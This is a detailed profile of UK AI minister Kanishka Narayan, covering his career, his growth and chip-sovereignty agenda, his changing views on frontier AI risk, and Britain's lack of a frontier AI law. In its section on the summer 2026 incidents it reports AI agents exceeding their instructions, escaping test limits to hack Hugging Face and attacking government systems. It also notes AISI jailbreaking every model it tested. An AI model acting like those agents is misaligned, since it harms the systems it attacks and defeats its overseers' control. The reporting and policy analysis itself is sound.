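# Kanishka Narayan, UK minister for AI: his record and public views

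## Who is Kanishka Narayan, and what was he appointed to do?

Kanishka Narayan is a British Labour politician and the MP for Vale of Glamorgan in south Wales. He has been Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence in Andy Burnham's government since 20 July 2026. He was the junior minister for AI and online safety under Keir Starmer for the ten months before that. The two jobs have covered most of what the British state does about AI: the institute that tests the most capable models, the drive to build data centres, the public fund for British AI companies and, until July 2026, online safety.

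Narayan worked in the civil service and venture capital before entering politics. According to *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, a profile from the AI news site Transformer, he moved from Bihar in India to Cardiff at twelve, later went to Eton on a scholarship, and joined the civil service after Oxford, leaving in 2016. He spent three years at the investment bank Lazard, then took an MBA at Stanford while working with Atomico, a venture capital firm. He then ran the European operations of Clocktower, which invests in financial technology, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. He also advised Labour's front bench as the party's head of technology policy.

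Narayan won his seat in July 2024 with a majority of 4,216. He spent the next fourteen months outside government, partly as a parliamentary private secretary (an unpaid aide to ministers) in the environment department. He used the time to make himself known on technology, launching a local campaign that promised 1,000 technology jobs in the Vale by 2030 and coding a small tool that showed constituents which words their MPs used most.

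### The junior post

On 7 September 2025 Narayan became Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, the lowest rank of minister, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government's description of the post, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, lists six responsibilities: AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute, the Intellectual Property Office, semiconductors, "tech for growth" and online safety. Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State, had final say over all of them. She also led publicly on protecting children online, while Narayan, as Dods Political Intelligence observes, became associated with growth and adoption.

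The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and researches their risks. It is not a regulator. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, renamed it in February 2025 to stress risks such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same.

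Observers expected more of Narayan than of most junior ministers. Leo Ringer, a former government adviser turned investor, told Transformer that Narayan had understood his brief from the first day. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found him concerned and open-minded when they discussed extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control over AI systems. The industry also looked to him for help with the AI bill, Labour's repeatedly delayed law on the most powerful models, and expected a consultation on it within weeks. There were doubts about how much power he would have, since his predecessor, Feryal Clark, had made little impression and a junior minister can do only what the Secretary of State allows. In Transformer's view, Kendall was less interested in AI than in other parts of her job, which might give him more freedom to act.

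Some of this praise came from interested parties. Transformer disclosed that its primary funder is Open Philanthropy, a major backer of organisations working on AI risk, and Narayan's head of office, Tom Blake, is a former Open Philanthropy fellow. Ed Bithell, who also praised Narayan in the same article, works for Fractile, a London chip start-up of the kind Narayan's policies were later meant to help.

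### The promotion of July 2026

Burnham abolished DSIT when he took over and divided its work among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. Online safety went to the culture department. The business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

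Narayan's new post is split between the Cabinet Office and BIST. The UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists his BIST responsibilities as AI policy, data infrastructure, AI growth zones, the AI Research Resource (a public computing scheme), AI for science, robotics, semiconductors, Sovereign AI, and AI adoption across the economy. At the Cabinet Office he is responsible for AI strategy, a new AI Taskforce, AISI, public sector adoption and, jointly with the Treasury, the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effect on jobs. The 2025 list did not name robotics or public sector adoption. The new one omits online safety and the Intellectual Property Office, which handles copyright, including the dispute over training AI on creative work. Some critics had thought the earlier remit too wide, Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level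 AI minister* for the start-up news site Sifted.

Narayan's post is "Cabinet-level" in the limited sense that he "will attend Cabinet", as the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) puts it, without being a full member. He can argue his case there when senior ministers take decisions. But he is a Minister of State, the middle ministerial rank, and unlike a Secretary of State he does not run a department or control its spending. He works under two more senior ministers, Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office and Jonathan Reynolds at BIST.

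According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the AI Taskforce and Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, chairs it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, while Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. Dods Political Intelligence sees a risk of overlapping centres of influence unless the government settles who controls the budget and the officials. It also cites a warning from the Institute for Government, a think tank, that abolishing DSIT could mean losing focus and expertise. Until July, a Secretary of State with a specialist department was responsible for AI. The minister now responsible is closer to the prime minister but has no department of his own. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much Burnham cares about AI and how often Haigh and Reynolds side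 with Narayan when money is short.

### The growth agenda he inherited

Much of Narayan's work in both posts has been economic, and most of it began before he arrived. In January 2025 the government committed to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 recommendations from the technology investor Matt Clifford on computing power, data, skills, public services and support for British companies. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) progress report listed 38 of the 50 as met. The results it cited included five AI growth zones, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, more than a million free AI courses for workers, and AI assistance on a third of the chest X-rays in the National Health Service. Starmer and Kendall signed the forewords. Twelve days later, on 10 February, Narayan promoted the plan in a speech to start-up founders and pointed them to a public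 dashboard that tracks each action.

The government has met a respectable 38 of 50 recommendations, but the unmet ones are concentrated in particular areas. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. Feng Li of Bayes Business School made a more basic criticism in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, arguing that completed actions measure how busy the government has been, but not whether anyone is richer as a result.

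Growth zones are by far the largest item. In these zones, the government helps companies build data centres quickly by speeding up electricity grid connections, easing planning and, in some areas, cutting the price of power. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* estimated that the measures could bring power to a site up to five years sooner and save a 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year. The five zones are in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, Lanarkshire, North Wales and South Wales. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Narayan (2025) described the South Wales zone as eight sites along the M4 motorway, including a former Ford engine plant, with about £10 billion of private investment and over 5,000 jobs expected within a decade.

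Narayan has put the total for the AI Growth Zones at more than £28 billion, and the official figure is £28.2 billion, with over 15,000 jobs. The number is accurate, but Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that it mostly counts promises. Responding to these doubts in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*, Narayan said that people should understand the sums as a pipeline of projects under development. His own speeches have been less precise. In February, he told founders that "we" had secured over £68 billion of AI investment since he took up his post (*Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum*, 2026). The UK government's infographic, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists the same £68 billion as "pledged since January 2025", eight months before he took office.

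In August 2026 the developer of the Lanarkshire zone said in the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures 300 million investment* that work was well advanced and that the first facility would be complete within the year. There is less evidence of progress elsewhere. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported that the property data firm Search Acumen had found few AI-related planning applications in the zones, many of them minor. Developers may be preparing schemes they have not yet submitted, so the finding shows only a slow start.

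The other half of the agenda is getting hospitals, councils and businesses to adopt AI that already exists. A month into the job, Narayan told the journalist Zoe Crowther that Silicon Valley might be better at building large language models, but Britain could lead as "the world's best adoption nation", with the health service moving faster than anything in the United States. In *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*, Crowther also reported the concerns of Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. Parker said that public employees felt pressure to adopt AI quickly, and that nobody in the public sector had an overall view of which tools were being tried, where, and with what results. Antonio Weiss, a former Labour technology adviser, replied that there was already enough evidence of benefits and that waiting for more would waste a chance to raise productivity.

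### The ladder of strategic leverage

By the summer of 2026, Narayan was talking at least as much about sovereignty. He gave his fullest account of it in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 8 July, twelve days before his promotion. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, asked how Britain could depend less on the United States, which had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

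In Narayan's view, a country is sovereign in AI if it can get the essential inputs and shape the technology according to its own values. Neither requires Britain to make everything itself. He rejected the idea of spending large sums of public money on a British rival to the leading language models, and warned that insisting on home-grown technology may leave a country with second-rate tools for its armed forces. He argued that Britain needs leverage, and described three steps towards it, which he called a "ladder of strategic leverage".

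**Secure enough of what Britain cannot make.** His example was graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Narayan said that one of his first acts as minister was to negotiate for 100,000 of them to come to Britain, the largest deployment in Europe. The nearest match in the public record is a plan by Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. A UK government press release gave the number as 120,000 GPUs and called it Nvidia's biggest rollout in Europe to date. NVIDIA (2025) said "up to" 120,000, with up to £11 billion of investment by the company and its partners. Narayan's figure is, if anything, an understatement. But if this is the deal he meant, his part in it is harder to believe, because Nvidia announced it on 16 September 2025, nine days after he took office and three months after Starmer and Nvidia's chief executive had made their collaboration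 public.

Growth zones are also part of this step, because the chips need data centres to house them. Narayan told the committee that the United States has about 75% of the world's data centre capacity and Britain has very little.

Narayan argued for buying chips from more than one supplier, because a customer with alternatives can bargain. He presented this as an old Labour insight about power. He had gone to see Groq, Cerebras and SambaNova, three challengers to Nvidia, and had pressed them and British chip companies to do more in the UK. This would help against a dominant company, but Byrne had asked about dependence on the United States. All three challengers are also American, so buying from them would help much less if the US government restricted exports.

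**Narayan wants to build British in a few chosen areas.** He named the design of chips for inference (running a finished model, as opposed to training it); AI for tasks other than language, such as computer vision or drug and materials discovery; and applications in fields like life sciences, cyber-security and defence. Two policies provide public money for this step.

The first is the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies under the venture capitalist James Wise. Its funding is "almost £500m" in Narayan's letter to the Lords, £500 million in his February speech, and "up to" £500 million in the progress report. In its first year the unit gave researchers computing time, including for a Cambridge project on modelling materials, and put £8 million into a data set for drug discovery.

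The second is an "advance market commitment" for chips. New hardware companies struggle to find a first customer because buyers want proof that a chip works at scale, which a company can't provide without buyers. The government has therefore promised to spend up to £100 million on British AI chips for public supercomputers, but only if a company's product reaches a set level of performance, and subject to due diligence. In his February speech, Narayan placed the scheme in a Labour tradition going back to Inmos, the chip company that James Callaghan's government backed with £50 million in 1978. He also announced that Fractile would invest £100 million in its British operations over three years.

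Citing Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, Byrne then objected that many of the companies that gain from growth zones are American and also get cheap electricity. Narayan's own announcements support this objection. His letter named two American companies, Vantage Data Centers and Microsoft, as the government's partners in South Wales. In Lanarkshire, the Scottish company DataVita is working with CoreWeave, which is also American.

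Narayan largely agreed with the point about who profits, saying that between 70% and 75% of a data centre's value goes to foreign chipmakers. He said Britain had to accept this for now because, without domestic computing power, it could not grow its own companies to serve the health service, national security or industry. Asked separately about devolution, he said that almost none of the £28 billion was public money and that local mayors, councils and universities had drawn up the bids.

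The argument is coherent, but it depends entirely on its third step, which has the least money behind it. By Narayan's own percentages, about £20 billion of the £28 billion would go to foreign chipmakers, while the chip commitment is worth at most £100 million. British start-ups would get to use the machines in a Bridgend data centre only if someone reserved capacity for them or they could pay the going rate. Narayan told the committee that in three to five years he does not want Britain still to be filling its data centres with foreign chips, so it can hold him to that between 2029 and 2031.

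## How dangerous does he think frontier AI is, and what does he want done about it?

Narayan's argument for leverage rests on the assumption that Britain needs much more AI, but he has been less consistent about how much the country should fear it. As a junior minister he talked mostly about harms people were already suffering. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) went beyond their instructions, he began to talk about control. By December he had suggested that the possibility of human extinction worried him.

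### Before the incidents

In late 2024, as a backbencher, Narayan said that catastrophic and nearer risks from AI both needed attention, calling for a "yes, and" approach. People who worry about AI often disagree about whether to focus on present harms, such as fraud, discrimination and abuse, or on catastrophes, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions and nobody can reliably stop it.

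He sounded more sceptical on 25 February 2026, when he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. He said people should not think of AI as "some radically new magical thing", according to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He called it a significant advance in capability but said the method behind it was not novel. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, answered that the effects were new even if the technology was not, and he agreed.

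The remark was partly a legal point. Narayan had been arguing that a company has the same duties under equality or data protection law whether it uses AI or an old statistical technique such as linear regression. He also applied the argument to risk. When Baroness Chakrabarti said that Britain has no system for approving AI in advance, as it does for medicines, he replied that AI was much more like the internet. He said regulators should mostly check compliance after release, while AISI examined the most advanced models beforehand. He called this "an appropriate starting position".

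Narayan had just returned from the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which he compared favourably with the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in 2023. He praised Bletchley as a moment of British leadership, but called it "a very insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk". The Delhi summit had drawn 250,000 people, including faith leaders. Delegates there had discussed small models that run cheaply and privately on a phone, and "here and now" dangers, such as those to children and to women and girls. He called this "a very helpful shift".

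The comparison is slightly unfair to the Bletchley summit. AISI came out of that summit, and earlier in the same hearing Narayan had cited AISI's testing to Chakrabarti as part of how Britain deals with the lack of prior approval. Crowd size is also a poor guide to whether a long-term risk is real.

His own programme in India was more balanced than his account of the summit. He met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway, and discussed child safety and violence against women with several governments. He also appeared at a launch event for the International AI Safety Report with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who leads it. The report assesses the evidence on the risks of advanced AI, and its secretariat is in Britain. Narayan told the committee about a fund that Britain and partner countries support for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what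 people intend. When Lord Rook asked whether Britain was tying itself to the United States in pursuit of a technology deal, Narayan cited these contacts and an earlier trip to South Korea as evidence that it was not.

### What he says AISI contributes

AISI is central to nearly everything Narayan says about catastrophic risk. In his account, it had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, and it is valuable because it works with developers before they release a model, when they can still fix what it finds. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that no other institute in the world had comparable access, and that he saw no need to change its design or give it a basis in law.

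This was part of his reply to Onwurah, who had also raised AISI's December 2025 report that its testers had overcome the safeguards on every system they examined. They used "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Onwurah asked whether he was confident that Britain could cope. Narayan replied that AISI had some of the world's most exceptional people for assessing models, and that their work let the government understand risks early and help developers reduce them. He added that he would never be so complacent as to say he felt "deeply confident", but that the arrangement gave him "some assurance".

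Narayan's answer was candid, but Onwurah had asked about safeguards that fail, and he described Britain's ability to detect those failures. AISI can tell a developer about a weakness before release, but it cannot make the company fix it or delay the launch. AISI's record of breaking every system is therefore good evidence of its skill but much weaker evidence that the public is safer.

He gave a similar account in the Commons on 20 May. Asked how the government was making sure that AI was developed responsibly, he pointed to AISI, to a growing industry of private firms that check AI systems, and to "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Regulation at the point of use means applying each sector's existing rules wherever someone uses AI. It does little about a model that causes trouble while its developer is still testing it, as happened two months later.

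### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what it meant for British AI safety policy, whether companies had to report such events, how confident he was in developers' own testing, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

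The rest of the letter was about Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford had taken what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what protected the agency's commercially valuable information. She wanted a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it.

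Narayan (2026) addressed the incidents, though not her questions one by one, in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the Commons on 7 September. He told MPs that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported agents taking consequential actions that their operators did not intend. In each case, people had set the agent a task and left it to work for hours or days, deciding for itself how to proceed. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase in a year. He said that most of the newest models were well ahead of this trend. He wrote that people's ability to understand and control these systems "must advance with them".

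In February he had contrasted abstract, long-term risk with the risks people were experiencing. The incidents made that contrast hard to keep up, because small-scale loss of control had now happened, including at the government's own institute.

Public alarm grew during the month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had 175 million views by the end of September (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). AI agents from American laboratories also reportedly attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, whose committee had questioned him in July, Narayan (2026) called the safety and security of the British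 people the government's "overriding priority" and said the government was keeping all possible interventions under consideration.

He gave his clearest ranking of the dangers a few days later at the Labour Party conference, when Ahmed asked him about Coxon's claim. Narayan said that warnings from people inside the laboratories had to be taken seriously and that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He was most focused on the general rise in cyber-attacks. He was also concerned about the spread of AI tools increasing biological and chemical risks, and about models that "go beyond what humans have asked them to do". But he thought the steps in the reasoning from there to a threat to humanity's existence were "quite significant and severe".

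Narayan therefore accepted the danger signs but doubted the conclusion drawn from them. His doubt is partly reasonable, since an agent that breaks into a website is far less capable than one that could overpower humanity. But he did not say which step in the argument he found implausible, so it is hard to know what evidence would change his mind. Coxon was also warning about systems that might exist by 2030, and one summer's incidents aren't enough to establish how those will behave.

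On 1 October he complained that there was too much "doomerism" about AI in Westminster. He said the government had to find a middle ground between that and its optimistic counterpart, "boomerism" (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). Less than a month earlier, he had told Parliament about agents escaping their instructions.

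### The plan of 12 October

Narayan set out what he wanted done in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to Parliament on the same day. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he took his model from the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate of four people to enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI, with its hundred or so specialists, as one.

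The history supports only half of his case. He says the early factory laws failed because nobody could enforce them. Britain's problem with frontier AI is closer to the opposite, because its inspectors have no law of their own to enforce.

His tone had also changed since February. He spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", though two weeks earlier he had claimed that Britain had in effect banned building superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual work. He wanted machines "that leave us, human beings, in charge", and told developers not to release systems they cannot control. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and cited measures on intimate images and under-16s as proof that the government acts. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) quoted him calling frontier AI a question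 of national security and "also a question of democratic power", and asked whether his pledges went far enough.

The written statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) contained most of the detail. In it, he confirmed that AISI would continue to examine the most powerful models before release and was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers and officials had worked for weeks with the laboratories and the US government to "retain" this access. In February he had presented the same access as an established British strength. By July Byrne was asking him about American delays to British use of some advanced models, and by October Narayan was presenting AISI's continued access as an achievement. The testing is voluntary, so it can continue only while the companies, and perhaps the US government, are willing.

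The most concrete results came from cyber defence. Two pilot schemes used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government software, and found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. He did not break the total down by severity or say how many weaknesses remained. He also warned that a breach was likely, as Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

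Within weeks, in late November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools.

On agents, Narayan said near the start of the statement that he would "establish a specialist capability" to respond to major incidents. He later described a smaller commitment, saying the government was taking "the first steps" and "developing our plans" with AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre. The plans are meant to let officials find out quickly what has gone wrong, contain it and help those affected. He was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover loss of control.

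The last item was verification, which means independently checking a developer's claims about building or running a system. This could matter a great deal for any international agreement, because governments are unlikely to restrain their own companies based only on a rival's word. Narayan suggested that British expertise in hardware could help, but he promised only to "explore" the idea.

### From Dumfries House to the G20

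Narayan said in the October speech that no country could deal with these risks alone, because developers increasingly release capable models openly for anyone to use. His immediate diplomatic aim that autumn was to keep AISI's access, which British representatives pursued at the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. His larger aim was to agree common principles when Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. He told Ahmed that Britain wanted to be among the "fundamental drivers" of those principles.

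AISI's role is to supply technical standards so that governments can agree on what a safe system or a proper test looks like. Narayan said the government would publish, on the afternoon of the Imperial speech, a first view of where it most wanted progress.

Burnham has since taken the lead. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the agreement he wants, a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how they manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the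 next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and he had called the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind himself.

The American government is the main obstacle. Donald Trump has called talk of AI risk a hoax and argues that slowing American laboratories would help China. Ahmed reported that the White House had reportedly warned G20 members against new global rules. Britain can draft standards without American consent, but a compact without America would leave out some of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan's emphasis on standards and verification makes sense because that technical work can continue without a political agreement.

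### Did he change his mind?

On the same day as Burnham's warning, AISI published a letter saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations". It had found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Within two days Narayan went further than he ever had before and "suggested" he was worried about the risk of human extinction, according to Lynch's Press Association report, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (2026). The stronger phrase "incredibly worried", from a Times Radio interview, appears in Powell's *Ai Apocalypse* (2026), but that account is second-hand and deserves less weight.

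Narayan can look like a converted sceptic. In February he called advance testing plus ordinary regulation an appropriate start, but by September he considered testing clearly insufficient. He went from playing down AI's novelty to saying in October that it could be more consequential than the steam engine or the internet. In September he thought the threat to humanity was remote, but in December it was troubling him.

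But he was never as sceptical as the February hearing suggests. In 2024 he wanted both kinds of risk taken seriously, and an AI policy specialist who discussed loss of control with him before he had settled into office found him concerned about it. In February he was speaking to a human rights committee straight after a summit about everyday harms, and even there he said he worried. His complaint about "doomerism" also suggests that he didn't convert from scepticism to concern, because he made it after the Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and his own statement on agents, when a convert would have been least likely to.

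His new job also gave him reasons to speak differently. Since July he has been responsible for AISI from the Cabinet Office, he no longer handles online safety, and he answers to a prime minister who has made control of AI a personal cause. After Burnham's warning on 30 November, it would have been very awkward for his AI minister to tell a radio audience that extinction was far-fetched.

The evidence suggests that up to October he mostly changed his emphasis rather than his beliefs, except that he came to treat loss of control as a present problem. Any change in December is harder to judge, because AISI's letter gave him a new reason for concern as well as a political one, and a person can worry about an outcome while still thinking it unlikely.

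Narayan's policies are better evidence of how dangerous he thinks frontier AI is than the words he uses to describe it. Almost everything he announced in October would help Britain to notice a dangerous system or limit the damage it does. A minister who had come to regard extinction as a serious possibility would probably also want the power to stop such a system. Narayan did not ask for that power in his October plan, and *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed it among the gaps in British arrangements in November.

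## Why has he not brought in a law on frontier AI?

Labour won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. His bill was to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make what is now AISI independent of ministers.

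The government repeatedly delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back to align with the new Trump administration. In June Kyle postponed it again, in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Narayan inherited the delay three months later. In June 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Holmes was still asking the government for its view of the case for an AI bill (Hansard, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

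The retreat from the promise therefore began before Narayan. But Kyle's delays were mostly about when to legislate, while Narayan has argued that existing law already does most of what is needed.

### Regulation at the point of use

In April 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about whether the government should require independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that AI has many applications, so Britain believes in regulating "the vast majority" of systems at the point of use. He wrote that AISI's job was to build up evidence about the risks and inform the government's decisions.

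That is a sensible policy for the vast majority of systems. But the question was about the rest, as was the manifesto's reference to a "handful" of companies. A minister can believe that appointment-booking software needs no new law and still want one for a model that can hack a bank. Narayan's wording allows such an exception, but he did not say what rules should apply to it.

The distinction matters because most British rules take effect only once a product is in use. Suppose a company trains a model that is good at sifting job applications and also at breaking into computer networks. An employer buys it, and it rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Existing law can deal with this, though only after applicants have been harmed. A rejected applicant can sue the employer under the Equality Act, the data protection regulator can investigate, and the employer can switch to another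 tool.

Then a criminal uses the same model to shut down a hospital's computers. The police may catch the criminal, but patients have already missed treatment. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. Enforcement before release would work more like the approval of a medicine. The developer could not release the model until it had convinced a regulator that the safeguards held up.

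Britain has almost nothing of this second kind. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan in February which regulators could block an AI system, he could name only the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places on automated decisions about people. She told him that three regulators had given evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights and that none of them could stop a new AI product from going into use, and he did not dispute this.

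Enforcement after release also depends on someone noticing the harm. Lord Murray raised an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to detect benefit fraud. It produced discriminatory results, and in Murray's account the government found out because campaigners challenged it. Narayan said the lesson was to enforce existing standards properly. He also admitted he worried that offenders would automate faster than the authorities could, and cited a new fund to help regulators build AI expertise.

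His answer was weaker when Dame Chi Onwurah asked what existing law left out. A Commons committee had asked for an analysis of the gaps in 2023, and Liz Kendall had since promised legislation to fill any that emerged. Narayan said he had not seen "a single look" across the whole of government. He cited one gap, in the rules on chatbots, that his own department had found and acted on, and agreed that he could not give the same assurance about other departments. Existing law may well be adequate in some of the areas they cover, but Narayan was defending it without knowing how much it covered.

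He gave much the same defence in May, when an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through AISI were enough, given warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. In his answer, reported in Westminster Brief, he again pointed to rules applied at the point of use and new powers over chatbots.

Narayan departed from Kyle's plan for AISI. He argued against putting it on a statutory footing, meaning powers and duties set out in an Act of Parliament, saying it already had unmatched access to unreleased models. But he promised to keep the question under review.

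Access is a reasonable test, since AISI cannot examine a model it cannot get. That access looked secure in February, but by November *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said it had "been under threat". By his own test, Narayan now has a reason to reconsider the question.

### The pressure of September 2026

On 8 September, the day after Narayan told Parliament about AI agents exceeding their instructions, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Sobel's would not receive it. Ministers were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national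 security.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI published the letter, which also asked Burnham to pursue an international agreement through the G20. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

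On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan in February, also called for a new law covering the whole AI supply chain and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators. It also found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, although those businesses are often less able to spot a problem. Narayan had told the committee that the organisations using AI were accountable for what it did, but the committee said this often puts responsibility on the wrong company.

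Liam Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject, but had published an article in The Times, which he enclosed as a statement of the government's approach. He wrote that the government was examining how its institutions and rules needed to respond as AI developed, but in the letter he neither promised nor ruled out a bill.

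### Has Britain already banned superintelligence?

Narayan was blunter at Labour's conference later that month. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Breese, his reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model based on the transformer architecture", the design behind most of today's leading models.

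The copyright argument has a real basis in law. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it under copyright, and copying that material in Britain without permission can infringe the owners' rights. But John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. One that uses unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how difficult and expensive it is to license so much data, and a rich company can overcome that.

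Copyright law also has little effect on what developers do abroad. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty alleged that Stability had copied its pictures to train the system. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of any training in Britain and dropped that part of the claim. A company could likewise avoid Narayan's "ban" by training its model in another country.

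The law could also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2024 Starmer's government proposed a copyright exception that would have let developers train on published work unless its owner objected. If ministers had gone ahead, they would have removed most of this supposed ban on superintelligence as a side effect of helping the AI industry.

The shortage of data centres is an even odder safeguard for Narayan to rely on, because his growth zones are meant to end it. The UK is also closer to frontier development than his answer implies. In February he had boasted to the human rights committee that many of the people behind Gemini, Google's leading model, worked at Google DeepMind in King's Cross.

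Nobody is likely to carry out the largest training runs in Britain soon, so Sobel's ban would do little by itself to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Its supporters know this, which is why they also asked for a treaty. Narayan could fairly have said that a British ban would be mostly symbolic, but he told his party that the ban already existed. That was wrong, and it might have persuaded some of his audience that there was nothing left to do.

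### The cyber bill as a substitute

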